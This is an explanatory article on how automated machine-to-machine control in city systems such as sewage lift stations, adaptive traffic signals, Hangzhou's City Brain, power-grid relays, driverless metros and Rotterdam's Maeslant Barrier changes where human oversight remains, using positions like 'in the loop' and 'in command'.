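# How far automated machine-to-machine control reduces human oversight of urban systems

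## What does it mean for machines to run a city system, and where can a person stand?

Cities run many of their services by machine-to-machine control, in which one device's output triggers another device's action with no person in between. A rising water level starts a sewage pump, and a fault on a cable opens a circuit breaker. People design these systems, maintain them and are responsible for them, but nobody approves each action. Human oversight here means people's remaining ability to decide beforehand what a machine should aim at, consent to an action, stop it in time, or examine it afterwards. How much oversight remains varies between systems and cannot be inferred from words such as "automatic" and "autonomous".

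### The control loop

The building block of such systems is the control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes its parts in a 2023 guide to securing industrial equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value or threshold that somebody has given it, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, which changes the physical process. Then the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

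A sewage lift station is an ordinary example of a city system run by machines. Sewers rely on gravity, so where the pipes would have to run too deep, a utility collects the sewage in an underground chamber, the wet well, and pumps it up to a higher pipe. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *Sewers, Lift Station* (2000), stations sense the level in the well with floats, electrodes or a column of trapped air. The controller switches a pump on when the sewage reaches the start level and off when the pump has drawn it down to the stop level. Engineers call this a closed loop because the pump's work changes the next measurement. A traffic signal on a fixed timetable is an open loop because it follows its settings whether or not any cars are waiting.

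Most stations have several setpoints. EFCN's training presentation *Lift Station Operation and Maintenance* (2024) gives example levels for a station with two pumps. The first pump starts at a level that suits normal flow. The second starts at least 12 inches higher, when the first cannot keep up. A high-level alarm goes off at least 6 inches above that, so whoever sets the alarm level also decides when a person hears of trouble.

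Choosing the start and stop levels involves a compromise. EPA describes wells large enough that the pumps do not start and stop too rapidly, and small enough that sewage does not stand there and smell. If a station runs one pump, with a volume V between the two levels, an inflow q and a pumping rate p, the well fills in V/q minutes with the pump off and empties in V/(p − q) minutes with it on. The full cycle is shortest, at 4V/p minutes, when the inflow is half the pumping rate. With 1,000 liters between the levels and a pump that moves 400 liters a minute, the motor starts at most six times an hour. With half that volume, it starts up to twelve times. Montana DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, notes that operators can adjust the floats to change how much water the pump moves in each run. Whoever adjusts them decides how often the motor can start and how long the sewage stands, perhaps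 months before any particular run.

After that the station mostly runs alone. According to EPA, a crew typically inspects it once a week, checking the pumps for noise, vibration, heat and leaks, and the control panel for switches in the wrong position. The Unified Facilities Criteria, a set of US military design standards, always require manual control of the pumps for emergencies, maintenance and failures of the automatic system. The manual override bypasses the cut-off that stops a pump when the well runs low, so an operator can run the pump dry, but the low-level alarm still works.

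Automatic control does not require artificial intelligence and is far older than computers. Bissell's *History of automatic control* traces feedback control to the float valves that Greek and Arab engineers used to regulate water clocks, oil lamps and the level in tanks, beginning around the third century BC. The Chemical Engineer's *Taking a Look Back at Control* describes a municipal case from 1880. William Fisher, an engineer at a waterworks, spent more than 24 hours adjusting valves by hand to keep the water pressure steady during a major fire. He later invented a pump governor in which the water itself opened a valve against a spring. With a governor in place, a person keeps the pressure steady only by choosing the spring and checking that the governor still works. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the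 general point that automation changes what people do as well as taking some of it over.

### When the parts belong to different systems

One utility owns the float, the panel and the pump in a lift station, but earthquake braking on Californian railways splits the control loop among several systems. The sensors are seismometers in the network behind ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early-warning system, which detects the fast first waves of an earthquake and estimates the shaking to come. At Metrolink, a commuter railway, the controller is an interface that the railway developed to turn ShakeAlert's messages into instructions for trains. The actuator is the railway's train-protection system, positive train control, which can slow or stop a train automatically.

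Machine-to-machine protective systems are spreading, and the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) reports dozens of them in transport, utilities, fire stations, schools and hospitals. At BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid-transit system, a server calculates the expected intensity of shaking in an earthquake. It signals trains to slow if that intensity exceeds IV on the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades how strongly the ground shakes at a given place. BART tests the system every quarter with a simulated earthquake during passenger service.

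Dividing a control loop among organizations changes who can see a fault and who can fix it. Metrolink analysed shaking thresholds and chose ones likely to protect its trains from damaging earthquakes without interrupting service too often, but it does not control the quality of ShakeAlert's measurements. On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismic stations. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centers malfunctioned, a fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

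The alerts that USGS describes went to phones, but a railway that brakes on ShakeAlert data depends on the same network. Choosing its braking threshold carefully gives the railway little protection from a false reading, because the system compares whatever number arrives with that threshold. The railway's staff also cannot repair a communications link in Reno. If a train braked for an earthquake that had not happened, an investigator would need records from two organisations to explain why.

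### Automated and autonomous

Such systems are usually sorted by how much they decide. *Autonomous cities and AI* (Geray, 2026), a guide for the United Nations initiative United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system carries out predefined tasks, usually by fixed rules and in predictable conditions. An autonomous system monitors changing conditions and selects among possible actions, within limits set by law, policy and technical design. The lift pump is automated because each water level allows only one action. Signal control that weighs live congestion and safety data counts as autonomous.

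Geray treats the difference as one of degree, separate from whether a system uses AI. Rules alone can produce limited autonomy, and a system that contains AI models is not autonomous if people make every decision.

Other sources define autonomy differently. *Autonomous systems*, published by bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital technology, cites the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A traffic controller that works out its own signal timings to minimise delay is not autonomous under this definition, because engineers set that goal. *Urban Artificial Intelligence* (Cugurullo, 2020) describes AI taking over the management of urban services from humans, but that AI also acts towards pre-defined goals. People who agree on how a traffic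 controller works can therefore still disagree about whether it is autonomous, because they define the word differently.

Geray's looser sense is more useful for cities because it distinguishes between systems that differ, whereas the ISO test would put nearly all of them in one class. But it still reveals little about how people are involved. A pump with a single fixed rule may run for a week without anyone watching, while an elaborate AI forecasting tool may do nothing until an operator clicks.

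### Four positions for a person

Researchers first described the person's role with a scale, the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Halfway up, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the next level, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top, the computer acts and ignores the person. In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues refined the idea by dividing the work into four stages, which a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it.

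Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected in a 2020 text for the STS Roundtable that a single scale can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. He notes that even Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. The lift station supports Shneiderman's objection, because adding a high-level alarm increases both the station's automation and the crew's control.

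The four positions in Geray's guide descend from these scales, though they describe the person's role more than the computer's.

With a **human in the loop**, the machine only advises, and a person reviews its output, decides what to do and starts the action. Metrolink began this way on one line in September 2021. The system sent an alert to the engineer driving the train, and the crew had to brake by hand (ShakeAlert, 2022).

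With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself within tight limits while a person watches continuously and can step in. Many water and sewage networks work roughly like this. In NIST's description, controllers at scattered sites run the local equipment, and operators in a control center see the whole network in near real time and can send commands. Geray adds that the connection must be fast enough for the intervention to arrive in time.

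With a **human in command**, people set the objectives and constraints but take no part in individual actions. Metrolink moved to this position on the same line in May 2022, when its trains began to slow or stop without action by the crew, though staff still chose the thresholds. The railway made the change because it expected automation to reduce human error, including delayed reactions.

When a **human is out of the loop**, the machine operates without human intervention, monitoring or the ability to override it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of electricity grids, where machines balance loads within milliseconds or stop one failure from cascading into others, and people are physically too slow to act. A NIST guide calls human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations, but accepts that people may be unable to meet some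 timing requirements reliably.

"In command" is the most awkward of the four terms because sources use it differently and it overlaps with "out of the loop". Geray's assessment form places it third on the way to full autonomy, one step before "out of the loop", where the person is far from daily operation. Sharma and Pursiainen use it chiefly for crises and disaster recovery, when routine procedures no longer suffice and a person has to take charge and make strategic trade-offs. The overlap shows in a protective relay, which cuts off a faulty power line at a setting an engineer chose. A person is in command of the relay over the years but out of the loop at the instant it trips.

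People's position in a single system can also change several times in a few minutes, and Sharma and Pursiainen expect this of infrastructure generally. At BART, the server slows the trains automatically. After a strong earthquake, train operators hold their trains or take them slowly to the next station, crews inspect the track, and the control center decides when to resume normal service.

### Four tasks of oversight

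The positions overlap and shift, so it is more exact to ask which oversight tasks people still perform. Goal-setting means deciding in advance what a system should pursue, how it weighs competing aims and what limits it must respect. Action approval means that a person consents to a particular action before the machine carries it out. Timely intervention is the ability to stop or change an automated action before the harm is done. Later review means that people examine what the system did.

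| Position | Goal-setting | Action approval | Timely intervention | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes, every action | Yes, by withholding consent | If records exist |
| On the loop | Yes | No | Yes, if the person notices in time | If records exist |
| In command | Yes | No | Only by changing the rules or shutting the system down | If records exist |
| Out of the loop | Yes, before operation | No | No | If records exist |

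The positions differ only in the two middle tasks. They do not specify who sets the goals, how well they do it, or whether anyone ever looks at the records.

Automation can remove one human task from a system and leave the others. When Metrolink moved from alerts to automatic braking, people no longer approved each action, but the railway still set the goals. After an earthquake, the interface quickly produces a report of which parts of the network the shaking reached, so that repair crews know where to inspect. The report covers the ground and the track, so someone has to review separately whether the system was right to stop a given train.

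Nobody has approved individual pump starts at the lift station for decades, but the time available for a person to intervene varies with the station's design. According to EPA, sewage typically stays in a well with constant-speed pumps for at most 20 to 30 minutes. Variable-speed pumps allow a smaller well and a stay of 5 to 15 minutes, which reduces odor. A smaller well probably also gives a crew less time to respond before a failed pump causes a flood, although the sewers upstream hold some of the flow. Building a smaller well can therefore reduce the time people have to intervene, even if the setpoints are chosen as carefully and the weekly inspection is as thorough as before.

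People can also lose control over a system's goals while still approving its every action. An operator who confirms each recommendation from a piece of software is in the loop by any of these definitions, even if the vendor decided what the software optimises and the operator has no means of finding out what that is.

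## Which city systems already act without a person approving each action?

Traffic signals, sewers, power networks and metros all contain machines that act without a person approving each action. These systems differ in how much control people have over the goals and how much time they have to step in. With traffic signals, this can differ between two junctions on the same street.

### Traffic signals on fixed and adaptive plans

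A signal plan consists of a few numbers. The cycle is the time a junction takes to run through all its greens once, the split is each direction's share of that time, and the offset is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next. If two junctions are 400 meters apart, an offset of 36 seconds lets a driver at 40 km/h meet green at both, which engineers call a green wave. Whoever chooses the offset also chooses the speed at which drivers meet green lights, and often which direction of travel benefits.

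Under fixed-time control, engineers prepare traffic signal plans in advance and a clock switches between them. The controller measures only the time, and nobody approves each light change. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that traffic agencies still use this method more than any other, mainly because it is cheap to deploy and reliable. Engineers keep several plans for each intersection, for different hours and days, and enter the parameters by hand.

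A control center can still intervene by switching plans. One of Toronto's three signal systems monitors intersections second by second and, according to the City of Toronto's *Types of traffic signal systems*, commands the computer at each one to run the lights from a plan stored there. If communication fails, the street equipment keeps the signals coordinated for about 24 hours, but the center cannot change the plan remotely during that time.

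Adaptive traffic signal systems change signal timings while traffic flows. Two of the oldest, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Australia, do this without waiting for an engineer's approval. Both detect vehicles mostly with wire loops in the road. SCOOT predicts queues and adjusts green times by a few seconds just before a light changes. It also adjusts the offsets between neighboring signals about once a cycle and revises the cycle length every few minutes. SCATS adjusts the next cycle based on how fully traffic used the last greens.

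However, *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) describes both systems as relying heavily on manually designed plans, from which the software selects according to the traffic it detects. Engineers also keep tuning the signals after installation. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau agreed to pay a contractor 4.12 million yuan to keep optimizing signals in five areas of the city during 2025, under a service contract for SCATS junctions titled *SCATS 信号系统技术服务、运行及调试（逐步试点）的合同*. The contractor's staff adjust cycles, splits and offsets, which SCATS also adjusts by itself, and they inspect and test the equipment.

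Surtrac, a traffic-signal system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, computes new signal timings every few seconds instead of choosing from a library of plans. Each junction detects approaching vehicles, schedules when to let them through, and sends the next junction a forecast of the traffic it is about to release. In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, travel times fell by about a quarter. People still chose the objective of reducing delay and set the minimum and maximum green times.

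Some cities combine several methods over a day. In Tongzhou, a district of Beijing, software adjusts the traffic lights at each junction separately when traffic is light. As the peak approaches, it links junctions so that a driver who has stopped once can pass three or four in a row. At the peak, it adjusts the lights across the whole area together and diverts traffic at the edge. *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes these adjustments as automatic and based on camera data.

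A study of traffic signals in Tongzhou describes three modes of machine control and no procedure for human intervention. It reports a 15.6 percent rise in average speed and a 32.5 percent fall in travel time on main roads, but does not compare Tongzhou with a similar district that kept its old signals. The study also acknowledges that the system needs to respond more flexibly to special situations, which are presumably when a person would most want to step in.

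London also uses adaptive control on a large scale. Transport for London manages around 6,400 signal sites and has moved its control system to a cloud-based optimizer, aiming to divide green time among pedestrians, bicycles, buses and cars. Such a system needs a weight for each group, and the choice of weights affects far more people than any single extension of a green light.

### How much does City Brain control?

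City Brain, the traffic platform that Alibaba and the Hangzhou city government launched in 2016, is probably the best-known case of a city giving AI control of its signals. The software controls some lights directly and also detects accidents and congestion for people to deal with, but descriptions of it often conflate these two functions.

The sources fairly consistently describe automated systems controlling traffic lights directly. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020) says that City Brain uses traffic information from cameras to turn lights green or red. Beijing Review's *Free Flowing* describes City Brain using sensors to control lights at expressway entrances and reassessing its work every two minutes. *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city* (Caprotti and Liu, 2020) quotes a member of the traffic police department on AI lights that adjust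 by analysing traffic flows in real time. City Brain can also change lights to clear a path for an ambulance or fire engine.

One of its methods compares the speed of traffic on the roads leading into a junction with the speed on the roads leading out, each as a share of the speed on an empty road. It uses the imbalance to calculate how much more or less green time each direction should get. It then looks for the division of green time closest to those targets, giving busier directions more weight and keeping the total cycle within set limits. Engineers choose the limits, but the weights are each direction's current traffic volume. The calculation uses vehicle speeds and volumes but not pedestrian waiting time.

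The extent of City Brain's direct control is much less clear. *Alibaba Cloud Launched 'ET City Brain 2.0' in Hangzhou* (2018), published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, reports that the system covered 420 square kilometers and over 1,300 traffic lights. Caprotti and Liu put this coverage at about a quarter of the crossroads in three districts and describe it as an expansion of the sensor network. A camera can monitor a junction whose lights still follow a timetable, so the 1,300 lights are best read as an upper limit on the number City Brain controlled directly in 2018.

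The city government's most specific figure is far smaller. The government credits 104 intelligent traffic lights in Xiaoshan district with 15 percent faster passage through intersections. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* also plots the signal timing at a downtown Hangzhou intersection, which barely changed through the day regardless of traffic. One intersection is little evidence about a whole city, but it shows that fixed timing and City Brain could both be found in Hangzhou.

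City Brain also detects incidents. Caprotti and Liu report more than 2,500 a day, with a stated accuracy of 95 percent. If that means 95 in 100 reports are right, about 125 a day are wrong. Officers receive the reports on their phones, and the system sends them to incidents automatically, without a dispatcher. An officer who finds nothing on arrival can correct the error, but a driver penalized by an automated camera has a harder time doing so. One taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu about losing three license points and paying 100 yuan because a camera had misread a pedestrian's movements around the car.

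In much of its more recent work, Hangzhou appears to diagnose congestion and then apply ordinary traffic engineering. The Zhejiang Department of Transport's *杭州交通治理在线平台项目通过验收* reports that a newer city platform has identified 299 congestion points and sorted them by type. The remedies include retimed signals, green waves across small groups of junctions, and staff managing traffic on the spot. By late 2024 the city's green-wave network was more than 400 kilometers long, according to the department's *杭州打造人民满意城市交通实践范例* (2024). The length is not evidence of how much of the network is adaptive, since a green wave can run on fixed offsets.

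City Brain therefore controls some signals directly and supplies alerts and diagnoses for a wider area. None of these accounts gives the number of signals that change their timing without an engineer's approval.

The results are also hard to interpret. Alibaba reported a 15.3 percent rise in average speeds in 2017, but Caprotti and Liu object that such measures cover technical performance over days or weeks and omit the wider effects on the city. *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report for UN-Habitat by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), also gives an improvement of about 15 percent in Hangzhou's pilot zones, but its principal author, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud and helped launch City Brain.

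According to the same report, Nanchang used City Brain to coordinate traffic signals and, in December 2020, lifted license-plate restrictions that had kept some cars off the road. Average speed rose from 31.9 km/h in 2019 to 38.0 km/h in 2022, although the city had 26.5 percent more cars. China had pandemic restrictions in 2022, so reduced travel may explain part of the gain.

In July 2025, Shanghai's upgraded AI platform monitored traffic, sent congestion alerts and diagnosed common problems across 33,000 intersections, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025). Staff can use a simulation module to assess a measure before they apply it. At one intersection, a longer green light for east-west traffic raised average speed by 14.4 percent.

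A separate congestion model was working at 360 intersections by January 2026, about 1 percent of the number the platform monitors. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) credits it with a 12.9 percent rise in average speeds and reports a plan to cover 1,800 intersections by the end of October. The model learned from police officers and signal experts, and it issues alerts within 5 to 10 seconds. Neither account explains whether an officer confirms a signal change before it takes effect.

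### Green Light, where engineers decide

Google's Project Green Light recommends changes to traffic signal timing but has no connection to the signals, and city engineers decide whether to enter each change. It uses anonymized phone movements to infer how a junction's lights currently work, then looks for small changes that would reduce delay. A typical recommendation moves five seconds from one phase, the green for one set of movements, to another. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that the program is in 18 cities and at 114 Boston intersections.

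In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, reports that the city has since applied recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalized intersections. Delay at modified intersections fell by 13 percent on average. The city later reversed the change at about a third of the locations because it had brought no improvement or had made matters worse.

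Engineers had reviewed every change, including the third that failed, but could not tell in advance which would fail. Measurements taken afterward revealed the failures that approval had missed. Within a few weeks of a change, Google reports its effect and recommends keeping it or rolling it back. This later review is not independent, though, because Google both proposes the changes and supplies the data for judging them.

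Approval matters more where the software lacks information. Green Light sometimes misreads the sequence of lights, especially at complicated junctions, and an engineer who knows the place can spot the mistake. The engineer can also reject a change that would work as intended, such as a longer cycle near a train station that might help traffic but make pedestrians, the main users of the street, wait longer. Boston's standards guarantee at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot crosswalk, however much traffic is waiting, so more than a fifth of a 90-second cycle is fixed before any optimization.

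Franklin-Hodge adds that some of the opportunities the software found were due to broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured plans. Retiming a junction around a broken detector would hide the fault. He also warns that Green Light does not analyse whole corridors, so a change that helps one junction can move the queue to another with less room for it.

Vancouver's agreement with Google divides the work in the same way. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reports that the city decides whether to accept each recommendation, and that Google receives neither a link to the signals nor the existing timing plans. The city made the agreement without competitive bidding because the service depends on Google's own map data and closed software. Vancouver's engineers can therefore refuse any recommendation but cannot inspect the model that produced it. Seattle's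 transportation department told Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that the program had found new bottlenecks and confirmed ones the department already knew about. Comparing the program's results with known bottlenecks gives engineers one way to check a model they cannot inspect.

### Sewers that hold back their own flow

A lift station pumps according to the level in its own well. Real-time control of a sewer network coordinates valves, gates or pumps at several sites so that one part of the network can relieve another.

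The need is greatest in combined sewers, which carry sewage and rainwater in the same pipes. A storm can fill the main sewer and send the mixture into a river while pipes elsewhere in the city still have room. South Bend, Indiana, placed more than 100 sensors in its network and, from 2012, put automatic valves at nine points where smaller sewers join the main one. The software compares the level behind each valve with the room left downstream. It gives more of that room to sewers close to overflowing and uses the valves to hold water back where there is space to store it.

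During a storm, the software adjusts the valves as water levels change, without anyone approving the movements. The utility decides what the software should protect and how full a pipe may get. It needs to set the fill limit carefully, because water held too high in a sewer can back up into basements. Pipes take time to fill, so staff watching the levels have minutes or longer to act, but one person could hardly recalculate the settings for nine valves continuously during a cloudburst.

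South Bend's overflow volume fell by roughly 70 percent, about a billion gallons a year, after the city installed the system. That figure compares volumes before and after installation, so part of the drop may be due to variation in rainfall or to the conventional sewer works the city was also carrying out. The system still appeals to utilities because sensors and valves cost far less than new storage tunnels.

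Some much larger water structures also operate automatically. At the Maeslant Barrier near Rotterdam, a computer controls when the gates close against a storm surge.

### Electricity

Electrical faults often have to be cleared too quickly for a person to approve the action. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and compares them with settings an engineer has calculated. If the readings indicate a fault, the relay trips a circuit breaker. On a high-voltage line, this takes around a tenth of a second. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, as when a branch brushes a wire, so a recloser restores the current after a pause and leaves it off only if the fault is still there after several attempts. Engineers can study the relay's record afterwards, but no one can stop the trip as it happens.

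A second group of machines balances electricity supply and demand. The grid's frequency, nominally 50 or 60 hertz, falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply. Governors, the controllers on the generators, respond within seconds according to a setting called droop. With a droop of 4 percent, a fall of 0.1 hertz on a 50-hertz grid makes a generator add 5 percent of its rated output. A slower control loop then sends power stations new output targets every few seconds to bring the frequency back to normal.

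Operators watch all this from a control room. They schedule generation, arrange reserves and can order a power station to change its output, but they do not approve individual signals. They are on the loop for the slower balancing and out of the loop for the first seconds after a large failure.

If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect whole areas at preset thresholds to save the rest of the grid. On August 9, 2019, such relays cut off about a million customers in Great Britain after several generators dropped out in quick succession. Network companies had decided in advance which areas would lose power at each threshold. That decision was as consequential as any an operator could have made that afternoon, but the companies made it without knowing who would need electricity most that day.

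Local electricity networks increasingly restore supply by themselves. Engineers divide a line into sections with remotely controlled switches. When a fault occurs, sensors on the source side register a surge of current and those beyond the fault do not, so the software can identify the failed section. It opens the switches on either side, checks whether a neighboring line has spare capacity, and reconnects the healthy sections through it. If a line supplies 1,000 customers in four equal sections and the second one fails, a breaker alone would leave all 1,000 without power until a crew arrived. With automatic switching, 750 can have power back within minutes, while the other 250 wait for the repair.

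The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 on utilities that had installed automated power-line switches with federal support. The switches cut the number of customers interrupted in an outage by up to 45 percent and the total minutes of interruption by up to 51 percent. The gains are much smaller on a line with no suitable neighboring line to supply its customers. Some of the utilities let the software operate the switches by itself, while others had an operator check its switching plan first.

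People can therefore have different roles in two networks with the same switches. An operator who checks the plan is in the loop, but the check makes the outage some minutes longer. Where the software acts alone, operators must still be able to disable it before a crew works on a line, because a switch that closed automatically could kill someone.

### Metros without drivers

Railway engineers grade metro automation from 0 to 4. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver sits in the cab, usually to close the doors and start the train. At grade 3, an attendant travels on board but doesn't drive. At grade 4, the system starts and stops the train, operates the doors and handles many disruptions with no staff on board.

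The train and the trackside equipment continuously exchange position and speed data. A safety computer calculates the point by which each train must stop, and applies the brakes if the train would pass it. A separate program determines departure times from the timetable. Managers choose the timetable, and engineers set the safe distances. Nobody approves individual departures, although on grade 2 lines a driver still gives something close to that approval at every station.

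Controllers in a central room watch the line through cameras and status displays. They can hold trains, cut the traction power, speak to passengers and send staff. Passengers can also raise an alarm. Doors along the platform edge keep people off the track, which removes one of the main reasons for having someone watch the track from the front of the train. Robotaxis lack this separation because they share roads with other users.

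Grade 4 is an established technology. Lille opened an unattended metro in 1983, and Paris finished converting Line 1, its oldest, to driverless operation in 2012. The International Association of Public Transport counted just over 1,000 kilometers of fully automated metro in 2018. The total has grown considerably since then, with Riyadh alone adding about 176 kilometers between late 2024 and early 2025.

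Automated trains have a good safety record, but there have been accidents. In 1993 an unattended train in Osaka failed to stop at a terminus and injured about 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching a train's motors, so the train set off backwards and hit the buffers, injuring at least 14 people. A driver would probably have noticed within a second or two that it was moving the wrong way. In 2022 a passenger died after a platform door trapped her on Shanghai's Line 15, which was built for driverless operation.

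Three accidents over three decades are too few to give a reliable accident rate. A fair comparison with conventional metros is also difficult because unattended lines are generally newer and more often have platform doors, which prevent falls whether or not a driver is on board.

### The systems against the four tasks

| System | Goal-setting | Action approval | Timely intervention | Later review |
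|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-plan signals | Engineers write the plans | None for each change of light | Staff switch plans, remotely or at the junction | Periodic retiming |
| Adaptive signals (SCOOT, SCATS, Surtrac) | Engineers set objectives and limits | None | Staff can impose a fixed plan | Traffic data; retuning |
| City Brain, directly controlled lights | City and Alibaba | None at expressway entrances; unclear elsewhere | Not documented in detail | Mostly speed and delay |
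| Green Light | Google chooses what to optimize; the city can refuse | Engineers, for every change of plan | Engineers restore the old plan | Google's report within weeks |
| Coordinated sewer valves | Utility | None | Minutes or longer, if staff notice | Levels and overflow records |
| Protective relays | Protection engineers | None | None during the trip | Relay and fault records |
| Automatic balancing | Grid operator, under grid rules | None | Yes for slower changes, no in the first seconds | Frequency and dispatch records |
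| Self-restoring networks | Utility | Depends on the utility | Operators can disable switching beforehand | Switching and outage records |
| Unattended metros | Operator and engineers | None | Controllers can stop trains; passengers can raise an alarm | Train, alarm and video records |

The entries for later review list what people could examine. Green Light is the only system in the table that always needs a person's approval, and that approval applies to a plan. Once an engineer has entered the plan, the lights change thousands of times without anyone approving each change.

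### Has anyone counted them?

There appears to be no public count of city systems that run without human review. Several governments publish registers that might help build one. Helsinki and Amsterdam opened AI registers in 2020 that describe each system's purpose, data and human oversight. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies should explain what people decide and review, although local councils take part voluntarily. New York City reports each year on the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and San José also keeps a register.

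These sources mostly describe human review in prose, one system at a time. An agency may report that staff "can review" a result without giving the share they do review. Anyone who wanted a total would have to classify the entries by hand, and the total would cover only the systems that agencies chose or were required to report.

The registers are also a poor guide to which systems act without approval, because they concentrate on AI and on algorithms that affect decisions about people, such as benefits or inspections. Protective relays, lift pumps and signals on a timetable use no AI and decide nothing about named residents, so they have no obvious place in the registers. A city could have thousands of these devices even if its AI register were empty.

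Case studies classify some city systems by autonomy, but not always reliably. Wise's *AI-driven urban transformation and autonomous systems in Budapest, Hungary* reports that the city's waste-collection vehicles and energy management run with minimal human oversight, while in traffic management AI makes recommendations and human operators make the final decisions.

The study gives exact results, including a 15 percent cut in energy consumption and a 10 percent gain in waste-collection efficiency, but doesn't link any of them to a particular document. Its reference list gives only the names of public bodies and a year for each. It also describes Budapest's waste system in one place as software that plans pickup routes and in another as autonomous vehicles. Route-planning software used by a human driver should be classified separately from a driverless truck, so this evidence is not enough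 to count the city's waste collection as a system without human review.

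## What does a person decide by setting a goal instead of approving an action?

The Maeslant Barrier, a pair of floating gates that protects Rotterdam from storm surges, closes automatically when the forecast water level exceeds 3.00 meters above the Dutch datum (roughly mean sea level) at Rotterdam, or 2.9 meters at Dordrecht, a city further inland. Nobody has to approve the closure; people made their main decision years earlier, when they chose these two water levels. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs it, a team stands by whenever a flood threatens, to monitor the process and take over manually if necessary.

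### How the barrier closes

The computer in charge, the Decision and Support System, combines weather forecasts, measured water levels and flood simulations. H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a report in a Dutch water-industry magazine, explains that the system calls in the operating team at 2.60 meters and starts the closure on a forecast of 3 meters. The docks fill with water, the gates float, and motors push them into the canal, where they take on water and sink to the bottom.

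Before the docks fill, the computer sends a message to the harbor control center. If no confirmation arrives in time, the computer issues a warning and continues, so the harbor is notified of a closure but cannot veto it. In *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues turned the written decision rules into a mathematical model. They at first treated the center's confirmation as a condition for continuing, until experts on the barrier corrected them.

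The timing also depends on the Rhine, because a closed barrier traps river water behind it. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (Waasdorp, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes two procedures. When the river carries less than 6,000 cubic meters a second at the German border, the gates close once the sea rises above 2 meters. At higher flows, they close at slack water, as the tide turns, which leaves room behind the barrier for river water.

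These procedures settle a conflict between four aims, which Goorden and colleagues list as protecting Rotterdam from the sea, keeping the port reachable, preventing the Rhine from flooding the land behind the gates, and leaving aquatic life undisturbed. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) reports that a needless closure would cost millions of guilders in lost shipping. Two of the three had recently helped to build the system at the software company CMG. The software's targets allowed one failure to close in 10,000 and one failure to open in 100,000. The second target was stricter because river water trapped behind closed gates could destroy the barrier. Whoever set those targets decided in advance which disaster was worse, so operators don't have to decide that during a storm.

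Sources disagree about when the rule first closed the barrier. H2O credited the computer with the storm closure of November 2007, although nearly 20 people were present, including a team responsible for decisions. *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, dates the first automatic closure to December 21, 2023, 26 years after the barrier opened, and counts every earlier closure as a test or an intervention by the barrier's manager. Rijkswaterstaat's official storm report, *Stormvloedrapport 101 van 21 en 22 december 2023*, calls the 2023 closure the first automatic one "at the normal closing level". The accounts are consistent if staff in 2007 chose a different closing level, or ordered the closure themselves, and the computer then carried it out. Before December 2023, then, the barrier apparently never closed in a storm without some decision by its staff.

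### Why its designers preferred a computer

A protective relay has to act faster than any person could, but a storm surge gives hours of warning. The Maeslant Barrier's designers chose a computer because they expected it to make fewer mistakes than a person would. Chaudron and colleagues put people's failure rate at about one in 1,000 for complex tasks, such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. According to Mooyaart's Delft dissertation, *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (2025), the design requirement for the whole barrier is at most one failed closure in 1,000. An operator who failed that often would use up the entire allowance, leaving no margin for pump or motor failures.

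The figure for people is a general estimate that nobody had measured on barrier operators, and it probably understated how often they make errors. The nuclear-industry handbook values that Waasdorp uses range from one error in 1,000, for a highly trained operator detecting something simple, to six in ten, for an untrained operator diagnosing a complex fault.

However, the designers were much too optimistic about the machine's reliability. Soon after delivery, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat doubted that the barrier met its requirement, and a new analysis in 2003 estimated about one failure in ten closures. Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the difference. The original analysts estimated a single failure probability for all the software's tasks together. The new analysts estimated one for each task, and even the lowest of these exceeded the original total. The original analysts also assumed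 a standard of safety organization that Rijkswaterstaat had not put in place.

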